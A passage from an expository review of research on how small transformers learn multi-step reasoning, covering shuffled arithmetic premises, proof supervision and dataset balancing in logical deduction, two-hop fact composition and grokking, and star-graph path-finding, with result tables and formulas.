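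Lin and colleagues found that doubling the network's depth to 24 layers made no difference when they trained it from scratch. Training on every possible order of each problem led to rapid overfitting. Starting from pretrained weights and adding more templates helped. The table shows results for five-step problems in random order. The second column is an estimate based on the 25% chance that each line subtracts its variable.

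| Five-step templates | Templates with all 4 variables subtracted | Accuracy, 2 subtracted | 3 subtracted | 4 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | about 100 | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| 50,000 | about 200 | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| 500,000 | about 2,000 | 95% | 81% | 44% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from these results that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. But the hardest problems are also the rarest, and accuracy on them rose steadily as the network trained on more of them. Rarity can't fully explain the errors, because the network trained on ordered lines had the same share of subtracted variables in its data and handled them well. That network had one rule that applied to every line, so it didn't need many examples of each combination.

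The two explanations are compatible. Shuffling removed the cue that made the step-by-step solution easy to find, and the harder task had a shortcut that worked on a large share of the training problems. A natural next experiment would be to shuffle the lines but subtract most of the variables, so that adding up the printed numbers rarely gives the right answer. Lin and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show that the task is beyond a 12-layer network.

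### Shuffling when the steps are written out

Shuffling had a very different effect on models that write out their steps. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on calculations described in sentences that take two or three steps to solve. Their method, symmetry-enhanced training, shuffles the sentences of the question and adds irrelevant ones, but leaves the solution unchanged. They also trained comparison models on unchanged questions with the solution steps in different valid orders. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

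| Training data | Sentences in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In order | 99% | 79.5% | 32% |
| Original | Random | 65.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Original | Reversed | 45% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Solution steps reordered | In order | 98.5% | 87% | 33% |
| Solution steps reordered | Random | 62.5% | 13% | 1% |
| Solution steps reordered | Reversed | 30.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
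| Questions shuffled and extended | In order | 99.5% | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Questions shuffled and extended | Random | 99.5% | 85.5% | 37.5% |
| Questions shuffled and extended | Reversed | 98.5% | 86% | 41% |

Changing the questions made the model's accuracy almost independent of sentence order, without lowering it on ordered questions. This is probably because a model that writes out its steps has to find only the sentences it needs next, whereas Lin and colleagues' network had to work out the whole chain in one pass. Llama was also pretrained, so the two experiments differ in more than the written steps.

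Reordering the solutions hardly helped with shuffled questions. It varies the order of the output, but the sentences in the training questions stay in order. Changing the questions alone also worked better than combining those changes with reordered solutions.

The method taught the models to ignore the order of the sentences, but it helped much less with calculations longer than those in training. With four steps, one more than in training, the larger model was right about 40% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter version's accuracy on ordered four-step questions fell from 23% to 11.5%.

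He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, tested both kinds of reordering on logic problems, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three datasets. When the models trained on answers alone, adding a copy of each problem with shuffled premises raised average accuracy by 8 to 14 points. When they trained on written solutions, adding copies with reordered steps raised it by 2 to 3 points.

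Shuffling therefore helped here even without written steps, unlike in Lin and colleagues' experiment. But these models were pretrained, and they chose between a few labels instead of calculating a number. The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, is also hard to interpret, because ordinary fine-tuning had made that model slightly worse.

To reorder the solutions, He and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the steps and list which earlier steps each one used. A step could move only to a place after all the steps it depended on. Three further experiments show how much reordering helps and where it stops helping:

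- Ignoring these dependencies usually lowered accuracy. The largest losses, 7.6 and 4.7 points for the two Llama models, were on shuffled problems from FOLIO, a dataset in which about half the solutions allow fewer than a tenth of all possible step orders.
- Shuffling the premises and the steps together was worse than reordering the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons.
- On one dataset, accuracy rose from 77% with one shuffled copy of each problem to 83% with three, then fell back to 78% with five.

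Some of these differences may be noise. When He and colleagues varied how strongly they shuffled the premises, Mistral scored 69%, 51% and 69% at three neighbouring settings. The 18-point dip is more likely to come from unstable training than from the shuffling, and it is larger than most of the gains.

The order of the steps matters less once the chain is complete. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reasoning models extracted the answer almost as well after the lines of a finished chain were shuffled. A finished chain already contains the intermediate results, so the model only has to find the right one. While the model is still writing the chain, it can't use a result it hasn't produced yet.

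### Supervising only the first steps

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether supplying only some of the written steps helps, using expressions modulo 11 with 20 operations. Each step evaluates the leftmost part that is ready, such as 7 + 8, and replaces it with its value. They trained a three-layer transformer on the problem, the first L steps and the answer, and varied L from 0 to 20.

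Accuracy rose with the number of written steps, L, and jumped sharply between L = 18 and L = 19. With 19 written steps, only one operation is left, so giving the answer is another ordinary step. With 18, the network has to do two operations at once, which it practises only once in each training example. Gai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater expressive power of a longer chain. Lack of practice seems at least as likely to explain the final jump, since three layers should be enough for two operations on three small numbers.

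They also had the network generate 16 candidates for each next step and used a program to pick one that matched the true chain. Accuracy then stayed high at every L. But each step's value can only be one of 11 numbers, so if the network copied the rest of the expression correctly, 16 random guesses would include the right value 78% of the time. The result depends heavily on the checker and doesn't show that the network had learned the missing steps.

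### When written steps help and when they don't

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without written steps on four other tasks in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. They taught 12-layer transformers single facts, such as a person's height, about 1,000 invented entities. They also trained the models on questions that combined several facts, but only for 90% of the entities, and tested them on such questions about the remaining 10%.

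| Task | Answer only | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four entities | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two linked facts | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

The sorting scores include partial credit for each entity in the right place. Every network answered all questions about the first 90% of entities correctly, so the ordinary test would not have revealed these differences.

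Written steps helped most when the network had to look up one fact to know which fact to look up next. They did not help it find an entity that met two conditions. The intermediate results were 93% correct, but the network usually failed to find the one entity in both lists of candidates. The written steps left the hardest part of the task to the final answer, much as Gai and colleagues' shorter chains left several operations to it.

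Pengmei and colleagues also studied how quickly networks learn. Accuracy after t training steps roughly followed

Acc(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k · (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))),

where L is now the highest accuracy the curve approaches, k is its steepness and t₀ is the point at which accuracy reaches half of L. For sorting with written steps, t₀ rose from 86,000 steps with three entities to 200,000 with five. Using 3.5 times as many combined questions lowered these figures to 55,000 and 118,000. The formula describes the curves fairly well, but training stopped at 200,000 steps, so the slowest case had only just reached its estimated halfway point and its final accuracy is an extrapolation.

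Partway through training, the networks often gave the right answer after wrong steps. The gap between the score for answers and the score for full solutions grew and then closed, and it was larger for harder tasks. For sorting, part of the gap comes from the scoring, since answers earned partial credit while the full solution had to be exactly right. But the gap also appeared when the networks compared entities, where answers earned no partial credit. A developer who stops training as soon as the answers look good may therefore get a network whose written steps don't explain its answers.

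### A shortcut that persists

A shortcut can also interfere with later training. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared BERT with ALBERT, its looped version, on shuffled chains in which each line changes the state of a simple machine. After training on chains of four lines, both were perfect at that length, but only ALBERT could continue to a fifth and sixth line. ALBERT's attention moved mainly from each line to the one before it in the chain, while BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first line. Redman and colleagues note that these patterns don't prove that ALBERT runs a loop.

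Redman and colleagues then trained small versions of ALBERT and BERT on a series of related tasks and tested them on chains that mixed the tasks. On the fifth line, ALBERT scored about 35%, or nearly 60% if its training kept some examples from earlier tasks. It reached 85% when it trained on the full mixture from the start, and about the same with a curriculum that combined the tasks one at a time. BERT did worse with this curriculum than with the full mixture from the start, even though the curriculum ended with that mixture. Redman and colleagues think that the shortcut BERT learned in the first stage had become hard to unlearn.

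## Logical deduction: removing cues that give the answer away

Lin and colleagues' network could skip the chain of shuffled equations because adding up the printed numbers often gave the right answer. Logic problems contain similar cues, some as simple as the length of the problem. Researchers have tried removing these cues from the training data and training networks on proofs as well as answers.

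A typical problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a query, and the network has to decide whether the query follows. Suppose that Alice is kind and calm, and that there are four rules:

- If kind, then brave.
- If brave and calm, then wise.
- If wise, then happy.
- If tall and wise, then happy.

The query is whether Alice is happy. The standard procedure, forward chaining, applies every rule whose premises are known, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The first round gives "brave", the second "wise" and the third "happy". The proof depth is the round in which the query first appears, here 3. A query that is among the initial facts has depth 0. The fourth rule never applies, because nothing shows that Alice is tall. Anything that can't be proved counts as false.

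### Two ways of sampling the same problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on problems of this kind. Each problem had 5 to 30 properties, at most four times as many rules as properties, one to three premises per rule and a depth of up to 6. Before training BERT, they showed that it has enough layers for the task. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performed one round of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10.

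They then generated training problems in two ways. In rule-first sampling, a program picks facts and rules at random and works out which properties follow. In label-first sampling, the program first decides which properties are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the family. The table shows BERT's accuracy by proof depth. The last row uses a variant of label-first sampling that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

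| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

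The test problems come from the same family as the training problems, so unfamiliar words or greater depth can't explain these drops. Forward chaining would solve all of the problems, however the program generated them. Training on both kinds of problem removed the failure on those two, but a small change to the sampling brought it back.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a problem provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more often provable. In the rule-first data, about half of the problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A network can therefore score well above chance by counting rules, but the reliability of this statistical shortcut depends on how the program samples the problems.

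To remove this cue, they discarded problems until the two answers were equally common at each number of rules, up to 80. They also kept the size of the dataset and the mix of rule counts the same, which makes balancing expensive. If a share p of the problems in some group has the more common answer, the developer has to generate about

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems to fill half of that group with the rarer answer. Balancing the rule count took ten times as many problems, 5.6 million in all.

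It helped, raising accuracy on label-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when the rule-first test problems were balanced, which confirms that it had been using the rule count. But 68.1% is far below the 99.0% of a network trained on label-first problems, so the rule count was only one of the differences that mattered.

Other cues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, since a rule with more premises is harder to satisfy. Combined, these cues predict the answer better than any one does alone. Of the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, so balancing them with unprovable ones requires generating about 5.5 problems for each one kept. Among those whose average rule length also falls in a narrow range, 97.5% are provable and balancing requires 20 problems for each one kept. If they also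 have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are provable and the number rises to 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues together is computationally infeasible. Their calculation assumes that problems are generated at random and most are discarded, so it doesn't show whether a developer could write the missing counterexamples directly.

### Pairs of nearly identical problems

Vompa and Tammet took this approach in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. In the example about Alice, replacing "if wise, then happy" with "if rich, then happy" leaves the number of facts, rules and mentions of "happy" unchanged, but now nothing proves she is happy. Their program tries to make such a counterpart for every training problem.

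To make a provable problem unprovable, the program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left. After each removal it usually adds a substitute, such as a rule with the same conclusion but premises that don't complete the proof. Where possible, it keeps the chains of deduction long. To make an unprovable problem provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion.

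The table shows how strongly several features of the rule-first problems correlate with the answer. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Original problems | Altered problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
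| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

In the altered problems, most of the cues predict the wrong answer. A provable problem with many rules still has many rules after the change, but its answer is now "no". Across both halves of the data, the first two features therefore have almost no correlation with the answer. The correlation falls less for the number of rules that conclude the query, and hardly at all for the ratio of rules to facts.

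Small differences within a pair also make the cues costly to use. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w sees only surface features such as these counts, and the features of the two problems differ by Δφ. To separate their scores by a margin ε, it needs

‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

The more alike the two problems are, the larger the weights have to be, and training usually penalises large weights. This argument doesn't rule out shortcuts in a transformer, which isn't linear. Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer could learn to recognise the altered problems and keep using the old cues for the rest.

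Vompa and Tammet also removed a cue that came from how earlier work measured depth. Zhang and colleagues defined the depth of an unprovable problem by searching backwards from the query until the search failed. When a dataset is balanced by this measure, forward chaining on its unprovable problems mostly stops after a few rounds, so a long chain of deductions is a sign that the query is provable. Vompa and Tammet instead balanced provable and unprovable problems by the number of rounds forward chaining needs.

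### Two-way attention and joint training on proofs

Most language models attend only to earlier tokens, so the order of the rules matters, as it did with shuffled arithmetic premises. Vompa and Tammet therefore let all the tokens of the problem attend to one another, while each output token still attends only to earlier tokens.

They also trained the network on written proofs as well as direct answers. Each training example has the form

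(problem, direct answer, written proof),

with a marker before each of the two outputs. The proof lists the deductions made by forward chaining and ends with its own answer. An attention mask lets both outputs read the problem but not each other, so the direct answer can't draw on the proof and the proof can't copy the direct answer.

This is intermediate supervision, even though the network writes no steps when it answers directly. Both outputs use the same weights and the same hidden states of the problem, so training the network to write "brave" and then "wise" can change those hidden states in ways that the direct answer can use. The masked sequence isn't essential, since putting the answers and the proofs into separate training examples gave almost the same direct accuracy in the main test (85.3%, compared with 85.7% for the masked sequence).

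To separate the effects, Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer networks with all 16 combinations of four components: joint training, two-way attention, paired problems and the MLPs in the layers. All the networks trained on rule-first problems with up to 30 properties and depth 6. The table shows how many percentage points each component added, on average, to the accuracy of direct answers on label-first problems.

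| Component | 30 properties, depth 0–6 | 30 properties, depth 7–12 | 60 properties, depth 0–6 | 60 properties, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +18.9 | +5.3 | +15.4 | +0.6 |
| Two-way attention | +8.4 | +2.8 | +7.1 | +1.0 |
| Pairs, with joint training | +7.1 | +9.2 | +7.9 | +7.8 |
| Pairs, without joint training | −0.6 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| MLPs | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

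The property counts are upper limits. In the first column, which covers the range of sizes and depths used in training, the network scored 56.8% with none of these components and 85.7% with the first three. The same network scored 97.4% when it wrote out the proof.

Joint training had by far the largest effect in the trained range but almost none on the largest and deepest problems. On those problems, the pairs added 7.8 points, raising scores from between 45% and 48% to between 52% and 56%. Half the test problems are provable, so guessing would score 50%. The scores below 50% suggest that the networks trained without pairs were relying on a cue that had become misleading. The pairs probably weakened this cue, but they did not give the networks much ability to solve the problems.

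Within the trained range, the pairs helped on average only when combined with joint training. Without it, they lowered accuracy on rule-first problems, the training distribution, by an average of 27.5 points. Three of the four networks fell from around 90% to around 55%. The fourth, which had two-way attention and no MLPs, fell only from 89.2% to 83.3%, and its accuracy on label-first problems rose from 56.8% to 65.6%.

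Vompa and Tammet's explanation for the damage is that if a network reduces its error only through misleading cues, removing them leaves it without a usable training signal. Hidden parity is an extreme case. Proofs provide another signal, since the network can learn to derive "brave" before it can prove "happy". This explanation fits the results, although they did not measure the training signal directly.

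Pairing also doubles the number of training problems, which could have explained its benefit. One experiment controlled for this by halving the original problems before adding the altered ones. With joint training, two-way attention and three random seeds, average accuracy on label-first problems in the trained range still rose from 76.9% to 85.1%. Keeping all the original problems gave 85.2%, so the gain came from the content of the pairs rather than the extra data.

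### How many layers a deduction needs

Joint training helps only if the network has enough layers to use what it learns. With two layers, it raised accuracy on label-first problems of depth 2 by only 1.8 points, compared with 15.1 points with four layers. Vompa and Tammet therefore trained much deeper networks, up to 128 layers, with all three changes and no MLPs. These are the results on label-first problems with up to 30 properties:

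| Layers | Direct answer, depth 0–6 | Written proof, depth 0–6 | Direct answer, depth 7–12 | Written proof, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With 64 or more layers, direct answers were at most one point behind written proofs at every trained depth, for all three ways of sampling problems and for up to 60 properties. Adding attention heads or training for longer did not close the gap. Adding layers without joint training did not help either. Accuracy on label-first problems was then 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

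At depths beyond those in training, written proofs generally scored higher than direct answers. With 128 layers and up to 60 properties, written proofs scored 83.0% on label-first problems, against 78.0% for direct answers. The exception was large rule-first problems, where direct answers scored 88.9% and written proofs 81.0%. Those problems have the same structure as the training data, so they are a weaker test of whether the network has learned to deduce.

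Forward chaining needs about one layer per round, so eight layers should be nearly enough for depth 6, but direct answers needed 48 layers to match written proofs on the label-first problems in the table. Vompa and Tammet used a probe to investigate how the networks reached their answers. The probe identified provable properties more accurately in deeper networks, including properties that weren't in the query. This would be expected if the network carried out forward chaining across its layers, but it doesn't show that the network used the decoded values.

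An eight-layer network's method seemed to depend on how many premises each rule had. With one premise per rule, the number of layers needed before the probe could read the answer grew roughly with the logarithm of the deduction's depth. This suggests that the network merged rules, turning "if kind, then brave" and "if brave, then strong" into "if kind, then strong", much as the shortcut for the lift merges tables. With three premises per rule, the number of layers needed was about equal to the depth. Merging such rules makes the lists of premises longer and longer, so working step by step takes less computation. The network may therefore combine step-by-step computation with a computational shortcut, and Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that neither method alone explains why so many layers were necessary.

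Another way to encourage a repeated step was to use a looped network, which applies one layer eight times. With MLPs, it scored 95.9% on label-first problems in the trained range, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers. Both scored 63.4% at depths 7 to 12, so reusing the layer did not produce a rule that the network could extend to longer proofs.

They also tried to improve the written proofs with reinforcement learning. The network wrote its own proofs and received a reward for a correct answer. In some runs, it also received a small bonus for each valid step and a small penalty for each invalid one. Training with the GRPO algorithm did not meaningfully improve results on the other kinds of problem. Training with another algorithm, FlowRL, made the network miss more deductions as depth increased, with either reward.

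All these results come from small networks and short artificial problems. The networks also received labels marking each token as a fact, premise, conclusion or query, so they didn't have to work out the grammar. Vompa and Tammet add that the pairs are hard to construct, make training less stable and leave some complex cues in place. They also say two-way attention is difficult to use in a conversation with several turns. Without these changes, open pretrained models with about 30 billion parameters fell to chance on label-first problems of depth 2 or more when they had to answer directly, but the Qwen 3 model among them stayed above 90% when it wrote out its reasoning.

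### Combining two stored facts

In these logic problems, the question contains all the facts, but a language model often has to combine facts it learned during training. If it has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Oslo, it should be able to complete "Ada's teacher was born in". To do this without written steps, it has to first recall that the teacher is Ben and then recall where Ben was born.

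Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer networks from scratch on invented facts of this kind. The training data included every basic fact on its own, and 95% of these facts also appeared in combinations. The researchers held back some of these combinations to test whether the networks could pair familiar facts in new ways. The remaining 5% never appeared in any training combination.

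In one run, the network had learned its training data after about 14,000 steps but had never got more than 9.2% of the new pairings right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Its speed depended on the ratio

φ = number of combined facts in training / number of basic facts used in combinations.

The delayed run had φ = 7.2. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on new pairings before it had finished learning the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change this pattern, so the mix of data mattered more than the amount.

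Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much the network has to store. If there are N basic facts, memorising everything takes (1 + φ)N entries. Looking up one fact and then another requires at most two copies of each fact, one for each lookup, or 2N entries. At φ = 7.2, memorising takes 8.2N entries, compared with at most 2N for the two lookups. Training that penalises large weights should eventually favour the more compact solution, and a stronger penalty did speed up the change.

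Activation patching supports this account. The lower layers found the intermediate entity, Ben in the example, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. But nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store facts that never came second in a combination. When both facts had appeared only on their own, accuracy was still zero after two million training steps. Sharing weights between the first four layers and the last four gave both lookups access to the same stored facts. The network then learned to solve these combinations too, although much more slowly than the others.

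Comparing two facts was easier. To decide which of two people is older, a network can look up both ages at once in the same layers and then compare them. Wang and colleagues' networks learned to do this even for facts they had seen only individually. The failure on linked facts therefore comes from having to use one stored fact to find another.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each position in the chain separately, which gives a more precise picture of what the networks could combine:

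| First fact | Second fact | Solved without written steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used second in training combinations | Yes, after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used second in training combinations | Yes, after still longer training |
| Used in training combinations | Seen only on its own | No |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | No |

When Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in all training combinations, the network couldn't use them there, even if it had used them in the first position. The network didn't need to see first facts on their own, as long as they appeared in combinations, but seeing them on their own made learning faster.

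New facts work in the first position because attention covers only the words read so far, so the hidden state after "Ada's teacher" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "was born in". Training on the single fact therefore also shapes the state that the second lookup uses. The effect disappeared when the researchers left out the single facts that also occurred in combinations, and when only 50% or 30% of the basic facts, instead of 80%, were available for combinations.

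Ye and colleagues seem too harsh in calling this success illusory because it is a side effect of shared hidden states. When they copied the hidden state for the intermediate entity from one question into another, successful networks often gave the answer that followed from the copied entity and the new question. This is evidence that the networks used an intermediate result to find the next fact, whatever caused them to learn to do so. They also found that the intermediate entity was readable from 92.1% of these hidden states before the network could combine facts at all, which shows that a value can be present before the network can use it.

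Real collections of facts contain far fewer combinations. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) started with Wikipedia-based questions that had about one combined fact for every two basic ones. They used a language model to generate more of both. For comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country, they went from 120 basic and 60 combined facts to 1,000 and 8,000, or 8 combined facts per basic one. For linked facts, they went from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000, or 6.25 per basic one.

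| Questions in short, structured form | Before, facts seen only on their own | After, familiar facts in new pairings | After, facts seen only on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two facts | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Following two linked facts | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The 95–100% accuracy reported in the abstract is for comparisons. Adding data barely helped with linked facts that had appeared only on their own, as Wang and colleagues' results would predict. The added data increased both the number of basic facts and the ratio, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The gains on comparisons were also smaller when full paragraphs replaced short statements.

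Training with the intermediate entity written out gives nearly 100% accuracy even when both facts have appeared only on their own, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). The paper's method, a looped transformer, makes direct answers more accurate without requiring labels for the intermediate entity, but doesn't reach 100%. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) instead changes the data, presenting single facts at the position where the network would process them as the second fact in a chain. Under some conditions, the network can then combine facts that appeared only on their own in training, but matching the position alone is not enough.

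## Path-finding: when supervising every step creates a shortcut

Training a network to write out correct paths fails completely on one very simple kind of graph, because each correct step in the input makes the next one too easy to predict. This is surprising, since finding a path means looking up one link after another, and the path lists the result of each lookup, so the training shows the network every step of the procedure.

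### The only difficult node

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a star-shaped graph. D arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the network has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. For example, if the arms are 5→12→7→3 and 5→9→4→8, the network reads the six edges in random order, along with the start node 5 and the target 8, and should answer 5, 9, 4, 8.

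The path is easy to find by working backwards from 8. The only edge into 8 comes from 4, the only edge into 4 comes from 9, and 9 is next to the start. The network has to trace these edges before it writes the 9.

In ordinary training, the network predicts each token from the question and the correct earlier tokens. It maximises

Σ_i log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_(i−1)),

where p is the graph with its start and target, and r_i is the i-th node of the correct path. Training then goes wrong in stages:

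1. When the network has to predict the 4, its input already contains the 9. Only one edge leaves 9, so the network can find that edge and copy its other end. The same trick gives the 8.
2. The network learns to copy quickly. After that, the later nodes produce almost no training signal.
3. What remains is the first node after the start, where copying fails because D edges leave the start. To get this node right, the network has to trace the whole arm back from the target. If one step of its method is wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node, so a partly correct method scores no better than a guess.
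4. The network settles for picking one of the D arms at random and following it to the end. It is right 1/D of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The copying gives the right node whenever the previous node is right, so it isn't a statistical shortcut, and more training data doesn't remove it.

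Their argument for why the first node is so hard resembles the one for hidden parity. If the method takes l steps and each could be any of C operations, there are C^l combinations, and only the correct one improves the prediction of the first node. They note an exception for networks biased toward repeating the same operation at every step, which would have only C combinations to try.

The networks were trained on 200,000 graphs and tested in-distribution, on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a pretrained network with 36 layers. Arm lengths include the start node.

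| Graph | Random arm | Ordinary training | First node only | Answer hidden in training | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

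To check for copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan wrote a random neighbour of the start into the answer and let the network continue. The network followed that neighbour's arm to the end more than 99% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the target, except on graphs with 20 arms. The failure is therefore a single wrong choice at the beginning, whereas Dziri and colleagues predicted that errors would build up gradually in long multiplications.

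Training on the first node alone also prevents copying, but accuracy stayed at chance. The network needs to train on the later nodes too, without being able to copy them. One way to do this is to replace the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless symbol, so that the network has to predict the whole path from the graph. The network then learned the nodes nearest the target first and worked back towards the start. But the task was often too hard to learn, and a 12-layer network trained from scratch learned it only on the smallest graph.

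Reversing the path worked much better. The network writes the target first, and each later node is the only one with an edge into the node just written. The supervision contains the same nodes, but in the order the procedure requires, so the network writes the difficult node last, after everything it depends on. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of this pattern in three-digit addition, where hiding the earlier answer digits during training helped, but less than reversing the answer.

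### Giving the network easier versions of the hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training itself caused the failure and that it would also fail on harder planning tasks, such as writing a story with a twist. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this and attributes the failure to excess supervision. Giving the model the correct previous node as input is a kind of supervision, and it turns most of the task into a different, trivial one.

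The networks in these experiments had eight layers, which should be enough, since Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), proved that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the arm length. With ordinary training, the networks still failed on graphs of nine nodes, even though they kept training on new graphs. Listing each arm's edges in order, interleaved with the other arms' edges, made some graphs learnable. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from attention that looks only backwards, as with the shuffled equations.

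Frydenlund then kept the edges in random order and tried several changes to the training, with five random seeds for each graph size. A run counted as a success if the model got more than 95% of paths right.

| Change | Why it should help | Is copying still possible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or replace some earlier nodes of the answer | The network has to follow several edges at once | For some nodes | Learned on small graphs |
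| Predict all remaining nodes at every step | The network has to find the whole arm before seeing any of it | Yes | Learned, best with a ranking loss |
| Name a random node of the arm as the target | Some targets are only a step or two from the start | Yes | Learned on small graphs |
| Mix graphs with arms of different lengths | Short arms need fewer steps back | Yes | Learned |
| Train on arms that split into two | Each split is another choice between arms, closer to the target | For some nodes | Learned, and worked on ordinary stars |

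All five give the network easier versions of the hard step. Suppose the path is 5, 9, 4, 8 and the 9 is hidden. To predict the 4, the network has to go back one step from the target. Going back one more step gives the 9, so learning to predict the 4 helps the network learn to predict the 9. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition. Mixing arm lengths works like a curriculum without a fixed order, because the short arms provide a signal that the long ones lack.

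The ranking loss makes the network score the remaining nodes in the order in which they occur. If σ_i[j] is the score that the network gives at step i to the node in position j, the loss is

L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) Σ_(k>j) max(0, 1 − (σ_i[j] − σ_i[k])).

This loss term is zero when each node scores at least 1 higher than every later node. A further term ranks the nodes of the correct arm above all others. At the first step, this gives the network a target for every node on the arm before any of them is in the input.

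The table is good evidence that the copying itself does little harm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* points out in its appendix that several of the successful methods leave copying fully available. Bachmann and Nagarajan's test with the first node alone also supports this, since the network had nothing to copy and still failed.

Some written steps didn't help. In one experiment, the network first had to write the first and last node of every arm in pairs, sorted by node number. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The networks found and sorted the first nodes correctly but couldn't match them with the last ones. Matching them requires only following edges, not choosing between arms, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm rather than planning. This format also left out all the nodes in between, which would have broken the task into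 smaller parts.

These results refute the claim that next-token training can't learn the task, although the ranking method goes beyond predicting a single next token. They don't provide a method for larger graphs, because every change stopped working reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. No graph in the main experiments had more than 71 nodes. The results also depended on the set-up, and naming a random node as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with the original settings, including a fixed training set. It still isn't known why the first node is so hard to learn on its own.

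### Search traces from the wrong maze

In the star graph, correct steps in an unhelpful order taught the network very little. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the steps need to be correct at all. They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Before the path, the network wrote out a search by A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the cell n with the lowest value of

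f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The written record, or trace, lists each cell when the search discovers it and again when the search has finished with it. A program can therefore check every line.

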